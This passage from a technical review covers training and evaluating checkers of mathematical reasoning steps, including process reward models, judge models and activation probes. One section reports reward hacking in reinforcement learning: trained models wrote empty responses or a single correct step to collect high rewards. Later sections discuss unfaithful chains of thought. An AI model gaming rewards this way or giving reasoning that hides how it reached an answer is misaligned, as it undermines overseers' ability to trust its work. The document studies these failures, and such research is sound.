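The weakest-link checker has a clear lead for the smaller model. For the larger one, its lead comes from GSM8K and MATH, while PQM does better on both olympiad-level sets. On Omni-MATH, the weakest-link checker located only 11% of the errors. Jia and colleagues also made small use of step labels to choose τ, trying 20 values and keeping the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

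### When right answers hide wrong steps

Weakest-link training treats every chain with a right answer as free of errors. But the human labels in ProcessBench show that many such chains contain errors, especially on hard problems. Training on these faulty chains teaches the checker to accept wrong steps.

To remove this problem, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 chains from PRM800K and used the human step labels to mark each whole chain as containing an error or not. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the whole-chain labels, without the step labels. With τ = 0.2, the F1 was 64.3, close to that of the same model trained on the step labels. So a checker can largely learn to locate errors from whole-chain labels if those labels are accurate.

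They repeated this after replacing some of the correct chains with faulty ones that they still marked as correct. Replacing 20% lowered the F1 only from 64.3 to 62.0. Mislabelled chains are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 64.3 and the 40.2 in the main test, which also used a different model and different data. However, the planted chains may be less harmful to training than natural ones. Natural chains that reach right answers through wrong steps may share certain kinds of error, which a checker could learn to accept.

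The method also works outside mathematics. On a set of chains from 14 subjects, including law, psychology and health, a checker trained with labels on whole chains had an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for one trained with labels on every step. The chain labels again came from step labels, so the test doesn't show how well training on labels from final answers would work in these subjects.

### Errors that later steps repair

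The weakest-link rule also assumes that an error stays in the chain, but thinking models often go back and correct themselves. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps before checking the rest, but they don't test the idea.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* accounts for the possibility that a later step repairs an earlier error. The method updates g_t, the probability that the reasoning is valid, using each step's break probability α_t and repair probability β_t. In the invented three-step chain below, the second step looks wrong and the third seems to correct it.

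| Step | Break | Repair | Calculation | g_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.7 | 0.77 |

The checker places the first error at step 2, where g_t drops below 0.5. It also assigns a probability of 0.77 to the chain ending in a valid state. If the outcome label marks the answer as wrong, training has to lower this probability, mostly by reducing the repair probability of step 3 and to a lesser extent by raising the break probability of step 2. A label on the final answer therefore also trains the scores of earlier steps.

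How far back the signal reaches depends on the network. The formula for updating g_t can be written as

g_t = β_t + (1 − α_t − β_t) g_t−1,

so the factor 1 − α_t − β_t measures how much the previous state matters. In the example, it is 0.2 for step 3. In the trained network, the median was 0.09, which means that less than 1% of a state's influence typically survives two steps. The network mostly judges each prefix afresh. The weak link still appears to help, because blocking the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered the ProcessBench F1 from 65.8 to 61.8.

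The main model's training data included some step labels, because it combined a fifth of the human-labelled chains in PRM800K with three times as many chains that had only outcome labels. The paper also reports results for each source alone, with Qwen3-4B as the starting model. The ordinary PRM in the "outcome labels" column gives every step the label of the whole chain.

| Average ProcessBench F1 | Step labels | Outcome labels | Both |
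|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 56.6 | 37.6 | 61.5 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | 58.3 | 56.2 | 65.8 |

With outcome labels alone, modelling the states added almost 19 points, and the checker matched an ordinary PRM trained on the human step labels. The quality of the outcome labels probably contributed, since the dataset's makers had used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to filter out doubtful solutions. This should remove many solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

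Step labels helped much less with choosing among complete solutions. Across six solution-writing models, the checker picked a correct answer an average of 74.2% of the time when trained on outcome labels alone and 74.4% when trained on both outcome and step labels.

The paper also used the checker as a reward in reinforcement learning, on problems where all of a model's sampled attempts had failed. A reward for the final answer gives no guidance on these problems, because every attempt scores zero. After training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% with rewards for final answers only and 63.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the step checker.

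### Step judgment from rewarding the verdict

The checkers trained on outcome labels so far score steps without writing anything. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a judge that reasons in text. The method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), starts from the observation that models judging whole solutions often go through the steps one by one before giving a verdict.

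In one example, the problem is to calculate 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The solution applies the rule that any positive integer to the power of 0 is 1, so it gives 1 as the answer. Qwen3-4B, as the judge, identifies that the solution swaps the base and the exponent, and rejects the answer for that reason. A judge that finds such mistakes should get more verdicts right, so rewarding correct verdicts might make it better at finding them.

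TIPS tests this as follows:

1. The judge reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right.
2. It does this several times for the same solution. A response earns a reward of 1 if its prediction about the final answer matches the outcome label, and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward.
3. Training makes the responses that did better than the group average more likely. The adjustment applies to the entire response, including the reasoning and the step labels.

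With only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, this raised the average ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7 and that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3 as prompted judges, while o1-mini scored higher than all of these at 87.9.

Some of the gain may come from a low starting point. Sun and colleagues measured 73.6 for Qwen3-4B with thinking, using a different prompt and possibly a different release. Either way, these models could already judge steps fairly well, and a model can learn little mathematics from 3,200 yes-or-no labels. Training probably made the models apply that skill more reliably. If so, TIPS would help less with a model that lacks it.

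The paper supports the idea with an inequality from information theory. Let R be what the judge can tell from the problem and solution before it starts to reason, Z the reasoning it writes, Y the true step labels and D the outcome label. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information about the step labels that the reasoning adds to R. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, H_b(P_e) is a penalty for the judge's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose H(D | R) is 0.8 bits, H(D | Y, R) is 0.1 bits, and the judge's error rate is 5%, which makes the penalty 0.29 bits. The reasoning must then add at least 0.8 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.41 bits of information about the step labels.

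Reasoning could satisfy this inequality by establishing only that an error exists somewhere in the chain. The outcome is either yes or no, so the right side is at most one bit. A seven-step chain has eight possible positions for the first error (counting "no error"), and distinguishing them can take up to three bits. The inequality therefore can't explain why TIPS judges locate errors so well, and the ProcessBench scores are better evidence that they do.

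The last term also suggests that the method should work less well when steps determine the outcome less closely than they do in mathematics. This is the case when an AI agent carries out a task with tools, because a poor action may do no harm and a good one may fail. On AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS improved results much less than in mathematics, raising the share of first errors located from 43.7% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 42.5% to 45.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

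### Training on chains alone

Gadetsky and colleagues use no step labels, outcome labels or reference answers. The signal comes from a language model's own probabilities for the symbols "+" (correct) and "−" (incorrect) after each step. To score the hypothesis that the first error is at step j, a program writes "+" after every earlier step and "−" after step j, then adds up the log-probabilities of these symbols:

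S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_t<j log p_t⁺.

For the no-error hypothesis, it writes "+" after every step and leaves out the first term. Suppose a model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after the three steps of a chain. The scores are −2.30 for an error at step 1, −0.46 for step 2, −2.92 for step 3 and −1.53 for no error, so an error at step 2 is the best hypothesis.

So far, the method is only a prompted judge that doesn't write out its reasoning. The new step is to join about 13 chains, each with its hypothetical marks, into one long text and average their scores. The marks on earlier chains then act as worked examples for later ones. Correct marks on earlier chains should make correct marks on later ones more likely, so a consistent and accurate set of marks gets a high joint score.

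But a language model continues any pattern in its input. If every chain so far is marked error-free, the model assigns a high probability to the same mark for the next chain, whatever that chain contains. The joint score can therefore be very high when all the chains have the same mark. Gadetsky and colleagues found two such degenerate solutions, one with the first step of every chain marked wrong and the other with no errors marked anywhere. They subtract a penalty when more than about 75% of a batch falls into these two categories, with longer chains counting for slightly more. In a batch of 13 seven-step chains, marking nine as error-free incurs no penalty, while marking all 13 that way lowers the average score by about 0.5.

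They then trained a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. The objective also rewards the PRM for keeping its predictions spread out, because without enough of this reward its predictions became nearly certain early in training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was both the scoring model and the starting point for the PRM. They took the chains from PRM800K but did not use its labels. Training took 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the labels. The finished PRM checks each chain separately.

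| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, one chain at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The baseline uses the same model and formula, so the gain comes from joint scoring and the training based on it. The average of 48.4 is higher than Jia and colleagues reached with outcome labels, but it came from a base model at least twice as large. The unsupervised PRM is still weak on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it located 34% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in about half of the chains that had none.

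It did as well as other PRMs at choosing the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with an average accuracy of 60.1% over three benchmarks. This result is weak evidence of its ability to find errors, because the test barely separates good checkers from poor ones. The PRM released with Math-Shepherd scored 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5.

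### Rewards that a model can exploit

Gadetsky and colleagues also used their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning. They compared it with a reward for the right final answer and with a supervised PRM of the same design, trained on the same chains with the human labels. For both PRMs, a solution's reward was roughly its lowest step score. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

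| Model in training | Final-answer reward | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed | 48.6%* |

\* Results from the last version saved before the collapse.

The collapses are cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task. With the supervised PRM, the models ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which still earned a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B began doing this after about 30 rounds of training. With the unsupervised PRM, it didn't collapse until about round 100, when it began writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it stated the two cases but never solved them. This response earned 0.99 because its only step was correct. Even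 a perfect step checker would reward it, so the problem is partly how the reward combines the step scores.

To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third with the ordinary supervised method, but used labels from the unsupervised PRM instead of human labels. The empty responses disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B learned instead to write its whole solution as a single long step. This suggests that the unsupervised PRM resists empty responses because of its labels rather than its training method.

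## What the final answer cannot reveal about the steps

Veracity Search and outcome-trained checkers both use the final answer as evidence about the steps. But some wrong steps do not affect the final answer, so the answer cannot help find them.

### When the answer leaves the odds unchanged

Take two sets of labels, v and v′, that differ only at step i, which v marks true and v′ marks false. When one posterior is divided by the other, the sum in Bayes' rule cancels:

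P(v | x, z, y*) / P(v′ | x, z, y*) = [P(v | x, z) / P(v′ | x, z)] × [P(y* | x, z, v) / P(y* | x, z, v′)].

The first ratio on the right is the model's odds on the label without the answer. The second compares how likely the answer is under each label. If the answer is equally likely under both, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so odds of four to one on "true" stay at four to one.

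These odds hold the other labels fixed. A step's overall probability can still change if the model's prior correlates its label with another step's. Suppose the prior for two steps is 0.5 for TT (both true), 0.1 for TF, 0.1 for FT and 0.3 for FF, and the likelihood of the answer depends only on the second label, at 0.2 for "true" and 0.8 for "false". Observing the answer then lowers the probability that the first step is true from 0.60 to 0.41, because the answer makes the second step less likely to be true and the prior correlates the two labels.

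The final answer doesn't change the odds that a step is correct if the rest of the solution never uses that step. If the duck-egg solution says that Janet eats 20 eggs a week, it is wrong, since three a day makes 21. But the solution never uses the weekly figure, so it is equally likely to reach $18 whether that figure is right or wrong.

Errors that cancel are harder to deal with. Suppose a solution wrongly starts with 17 eggs and later writes "14 − 4 = 9", which brings it back to $18. A model that accepts both steps gets $18 from the chain, and a model that rejects both can get it from the question. If $18 has a likelihood of 0.8 in these two cases and 0.4 when the model rejects only one step, seeing that answer makes it more likely that the two steps have the same label. The relative probability that both are right or both are wrong still depends on the prior.

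The last case is a model that works out the answer from the question and ignores the written steps. The likelihood is then the same for all 2^N sets of labels, so the posterior equals the prior.

### Physics solutions with and without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps judge models. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question in numbered steps, and any errors in the resulting 237 solutions were the models' own. There were no errors in 130 of the solutions. Of the 107 with errors, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

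Each solution's label was the first step that makes a false claim, even if the claim is irrelevant or a later step corrects it. Unlike in ProcessBench, a missing justification did not count as an error. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 in a structured debate. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

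People found it much harder to agree on where an error was than on whether there was one. In a pilot study, six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions. In 86% of cases, pairs of annotators agreed on whether the solution contained an error, but they agreed on the exact step in only 43%, or 64% if neighbouring steps count. In the main study, the physicists and the models named the same step in 51% of the cases where both named one. The expert labellers of ProcessBench had similar trouble with olympiad-level problems.

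Eight judge models then looked for the first false step under several conditions. The table shows their average results. Exact localization is the share of the 107 faulty solutions in which a judge named the labelled step.

| What the judge knew about the answer | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
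| The reference answer, described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The same, but only after giving a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Balanced accuracy here measures how well a judge tells faulty solutions from error-free ones. Giving judges the answer raised balanced accuracy by 0.159 and exact localization by 0.118. Judges with the answer missed 17% of the faulty solutions, down from 38% without it, but they placed the error too late in 35% of them, up from 21%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that judges may work backwards from the conclusion, although the experiment can't confirm this.

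Uncertain labels may make the gain in localization look smaller than it is. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models all picked the step given in the final label, exact localization rose from 0.382 to 0.632. The errors in those solutions are probably the clearest, so the larger gain may not apply to the rest.

A program that flagged a solution whenever its final answer differed from the reference, without reading the steps, would detect faulty solutions better than the average judge. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. The best judge that was not given the answer, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844. But the program would miss all 24 faulty solutions with right answers, and it couldn't locate any error.

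When the judges knew the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 0.299. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). The judges showed no clear improvement on these solutions even though the prompt had warned them that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

It is reasonable for a judge to flag solutions with right answers less often, since only 16% of them contain an error, compared with 45% of all 237 solutions. The judges began flagging fewer right-answer solutions overall, which removed false alarms but also some correct detections. Their balanced accuracy on these solutions hardly changed, rising from 0.586 to 0.597.

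### Swapping the answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the eight judges by keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer that the prompt described as correct.

In the first test, the judges read 82 solutions with wrong answers, and the prompt presented each wrong answer as the correct one. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the prompt gave the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when it gave no answer. Even Fable 5, a skilled judge, flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer but 19% when given the false one.

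The false answer even made judges miss errors they could find without being given an answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had identified the exact step with the error. Judges accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, compared with only two when given the true answer.

The second test used 50 clean solutions and presented a wrong answer from another model as correct. The share of solutions the judge flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new alarms, the judge blamed a step before the conclusion, although the reference labels contain no error there. A judge that expects an error can apparently report one in sound reasoning, so its objection to a specific step is weaker evidence of an error than it may seem.

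Reference answers can also be wrong unintentionally. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the exam and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept.

### How much rests on 24 solutions

The finding about right-answer solutions is the least certain part of the study. It relies on 24 cases, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of them. The people and models that labeled the solutions also knew the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions with right answers. The swapped-answer tests don't depend on these 24 cases, although the second test assumes that the 50 clean solutions are clean.

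Most of the 24 errors were also harmless. Eight occurred in explorations that the solution abandoned or repaired. Seven were in side claims, such as one about the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude. Another seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result. In one of these, a factor that could only be +1 or −1 had the wrong sign, but it appeared twice in the product, so the two errors cancelled.

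Only two solutions had no valid argument for their right answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain quantity. The solution gave the right direction, but its argument was about a different quantity. Two cases are too few for the study to show how well judges detect a right answer that rests on a bad argument, which is the case that matters most to someone who relies on the reasoning.

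### What carries over to Veracity Search

The judges in these experiments wrote verdicts, and the smallest had 32 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues instead compared probabilities, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size. The argument about the odds still applies, because Veracity Search (VS) uses the same formula. When a flip leaves the likelihood of the answer unchanged, VS accepts or rejects it based on the prior alone.

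Kim and colleagues contrast VS with reward models trained on outcomes, which they say can reward steps that are useful but incorrect. VS differs from these models because its labels represent whether steps are true. But the answer gives VS evidence about labels only when they make y* more or less likely, so this part of its evidence also depends on what is useful for predicting the answer.

The formula also implies that a false reference answer should cause VS to mislabel steps. In the invented example about Fae the cat, the false second step has a probability of 0.70 of being true under the prior, and 0.43 given the correct reference answer. If the search used the opposite answer, the likelihoods for TT, TF, FT and FF would be 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The false step's probability of being true would then rise to 0.86, and a search for the best labels would mark both steps true.

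Kim and colleagues didn't run a swapped-answer test of this kind or report the accuracy of VS separately for chains with right and wrong final answers. Separate accuracies would show whether VS shares the judges' weakness. They could compare the two using the chains Qwen3-4B wrote itself, since roughly a quarter of its original answers were wrong.

### When answers depend on the written steps

How often the final answer is informative about the steps depends on how closely a model follows its own chain of reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains that had led the model to the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Alterations included different numbers, reversed conclusions and confident claims that a wrong answer was right.

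Jia and Mu sorted the 21,238 continuations into three groups. In a *bypass*, the model ignores the altered step and still reaches the right answer. In a *self-correction*, it points out the mistake and recovers. In *error propagation*, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. The table covers GSM8K, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

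| Dataset | Error propagation | Self-correction | Bypass | Accuracy without alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |

On GSM8K, the model still reached the right answer in 96% of cases after a wrong step, so checking only the final answer would miss almost all of these errors. It catches more of them on harder tasks because the model relies more on what it has written.

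The distinction between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the prompt for the model that classified the chains, the bypass share among recovered chains ranged from 4% to 89%. Error propagation is a more reliable category, but the BBH figure is probably too high. Two human annotators found propagation in 24% of a random sample of BBH continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. Most of the labeling errors came from faulty scoring of answers that are words or letters. The annotators found propagation in 15% of the MMLU sample and 0% of the GSM8K sample, so the ranking of the benchmarks did not change.

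The kind of alteration also differed between the datasets, which could explain some of the contrast. Jia and Mu therefore tested changed numbers on a multistep arithmetic task from BBH. These errors propagated in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for changed numbers on GSM8K. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does the kind of error, since errors expressed in words propagated in only 18.6% of cases on the same arithmetic task.

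Results from two other models show that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B followed the altered step more often than Gemma did, in 12% of cases on GSM8K and 66% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, was less accurate than Gemma on both benchmarks but followed the altered step in only 5% and 17% of cases, probably because its training taught it to check its work.

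These rates may understate how often natural errors spread. Every altered chain came from a question the model could already answer, and the model hadn't made the error itself. A model that misreads a question may well repeat the misreading in later steps.

The rates also don't apply directly to VS, because Jia and Mu's models could reason further after the wrong step, while VS measures the probability of the answer immediately after the labels. A small model with no room to recalculate may depend more on the chain. Still, the GSM8K result suggests another possible reason VS gained least on that dataset. If a model can partly work out the answer from the question, flipping a label changes the answer's probability less.

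### Unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use

Researchers call a chain *unfaithful* if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A chain can be unfaithful even if every step is true, because the model may have settled on the answer for another reason. In that case, the answer isn't evidence for the steps.

Altered chains are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary prompts to look for unfaithful reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both. For the first question, it reasoned correctly that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no useful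 meaning for places on different continents.

A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Among 15 models, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

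The rewording might also cause a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could be faithful but mistaken. Arcuschin and colleagues find that this can't explain every case, because in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the stated facts did not.

Their second experiment deals more directly with wrong steps behind right answers. They collected correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and searched the solutions for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. One problem is to find every n for which positive integers satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n of 2 or more. Its final answer, n = 1, is correct. When the same model evaluated this step in a separate conversation,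 it judged the deduction invalid.

The solution also gives wrong values in its example for n = 1. It states that a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, which makes the two sides 15 and 8, but then calculates with b = 2 and c = 3, which makes the sides equal. A checker that relied on the final answer would have no reason to question either step.

Models took such shortcuts less often with thinking turned on, in all three model families tested. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates they measured as lower bounds, not precise estimates, because they had few correct solutions for each model.

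### How the signal from an early step fades

Even when a step affects the answer, its influence can be too weak to learn from. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) explains this mathematically for any process with many stages and one final test, including chip manufacturing and reasoning chains.

In a simple model, reasoning is always either sound or unsound, and each new step has a 10% chance of switching it from one to the other. If one chain is sound after step t and another is unsound, their chances of being sound one step later differ by 0.8. The difference is 0.33 after five steps, 0.11 after ten, and 0.01 after 20. By then, a chain is almost equally likely to be sound whether or not step t was wrong.

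Emadi generalizes this to any number of states. He measures how far apart the two cases are with the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q, where P and Q are the probabilities of each state when step t is right and when it is wrong. Let this be Δ² just after step t, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it. In a chain of H steps, the divergence that reaches the outcome is then at most

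η^(H−t) × Δ².

To tell the two cases apart from outcomes alone, with error probabilities that add up to at most ε, one needs at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

outcomes. If η is 0.9, Δ² is 0.1 and ε is 0.1, that is about 23 outcomes for a step ten places from the end, 1,570 for a step 50 places away and 305,000 for a step 100 places away. The distance at which the requirement exceeds the available data is the *critical horizon*. With a million outcomes, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7.

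The result depends on several assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the present one. For language models, Emadi takes the state to be the meaning of the solution so far, whatever its wording.
- Every later step loses some information, so η is strictly below 1. If each state leads to its own distinct successor, η is 1 and nothing fades.
- Later steps work in the same way whether or not step t was wrong.
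- The test uses only the outcomes, which depend only on the final state.

The second assumption is hard to check for real reasoning. Emadi confirms the predicted decay on artificial chains of ten states, but he built those chains to have a known η, so the match verifies the mathematics but doesn't show that it fits language models. His experiments with GSM8K test other parts of the theory.

Jia and Mu's results suggest the opposite, at least for short chains. Errors a quarter of the way through a chain led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. More steps can build on an early mistake. These results are consistent with the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the signal and allows an early error to start out larger. But they mean that an error's distance from the end doesn't reliably predict how much it affects the answer.

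### Why outcome-trained checkers can still work

Checkers trained on outcome labels do learn to locate errors. The judge trained with TIPS reached a ProcessBench F1 of 85.2 from only 3,200 labels. This is compatible with Emadi's limit partly because the chains are short. ProcessBench solutions usually have five to nine steps, while the 445,000 outcomes that Jia and colleagues trained on would give a horizon of about 30 steps even if η were as low as 0.7 and Δ² were 0.1.

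A second reason is that these checkers read the steps. Emadi's bound applies to a test that has to judge one step from a series of outcomes. A trained checker can learn to recognize a false multiplication from chains where it comes just before the answer, then spot one at the start of another chain. It is also built from a language model that can already do a good deal of mathematics. The bound doesn't account for either advantage.

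Other theoretical work finds a smaller disadvantage for outcome labels. As Emadi summarizes it, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that learning from outcomes takes at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels, provided the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi argues that long reasoning does not meet this condition, because the coverage needed grows exponentially with length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that outcome labels require roughly n / ln n times as many examples as step labels for a chain of n steps without redundancy. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100, a substantial increase but far from exponential.

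Harmless errors are a different problem, and more data doesn't solve it. If a certain kind of false step never changes the final answer, more outcomes add no evidence against it. A label for whether a chain contains any error does carry information about every step, because it changes whenever a single step in an otherwise sound chain goes wrong. When Jia and colleagues trained a checker on such labels, it did almost as well as one trained on step labels.

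Labelling a few intermediate steps addresses both problems. Under Emadi's assumptions, evenly spaced checks are best when every step loses information at the same rate. In a 100-step chain with the values above, one check at the midpoint reduces the minimum number of chains for the hardest step from 305,000 to 1,570. A check that examines the reasoning itself could also catch an error that later steps would cancel.

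## Finding errors in a model's internal activations

Judges, step checkers and Veracity Search all use the text of a reasoning chain or the probabilities a model assigns to text. A model produces both by computing many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Some researchers look for signs of a wrong step directly in these activations.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state of up to several thousand numbers for every token. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so a 200-token reasoning chain has 7,200 hidden states to choose from.

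A *probe* is a small classifier that reads hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe calculates

p(error) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The classification head of a PRM also reads hidden states, but training a PRM usually changes the whole model.

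What a probe can detect depends on the layer and token it reads and the labels it is trained on. A probe trained with outcome labels on the hidden state of a chain's last token can predict whether the final answer is wrong, but it can't identify the wrong step. A probe has to read a hidden state from each step to do that.

Probe studies usually report AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.5. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

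### An early signal of a wrong answer

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models attempt 100 problems from MATH. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the problems and testing on the rest. They also tested five of the probes on 200 new problems.

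| Model | Right answers | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |

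The paper's headline figure of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B alone. The score for Qwen2.5-72B is even higher, possibly because many of its chains were cut off before reaching an answer. That model solved fewer problems than Qwen2.5-3B, and the listed settings limit chains to 512 tokens (1,024 in some runs). A probe on the last token could identify an unfinished chain without detecting any mistake.

The models' stated confidence was much less informative. Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. In one problem, 52 cows each give five litres of milk a day. The model calculated a week's milk as 260 × 30 litres instead of 260 × 7 and rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave a 93% probability of error.

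Yuan and colleagues also trained a probe on activations at the end of the first step, and it had an AUROC of 0.79. A probe on the last token scored 0.80 on the same 89 chains, so nearly all of the signal was already present by the end of the first step. A classifier that used only the words of the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models conceal what they detect.

That comparison doesn't show that the model is concealing anything. The text classifier counts words, so it can extract much less information from text than a language model can. Its input was also only the first step, whereas the hidden state at that point reflects the question too. A model computes its hidden states from the question and the steps, so a good enough classifier could recover from that text anything the hidden states contain about the chain.

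### A wrong step or a hard problem?

A probe that predicts failure after one reasoning step may be responding to the problem's difficulty, since the chain may not contain an error yet. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a probe on the last token of the question, before any reasoning, could separate the competition problems a model would solve from those it would fail.

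One control compares right and wrong chains for the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong chains, which left 13 to 24 per model. For Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored wrong chains higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69. The difference was only 0.13 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-14B. For the DeepSeek model, the probe scored right chains higher, although that result could easily be due to chance.

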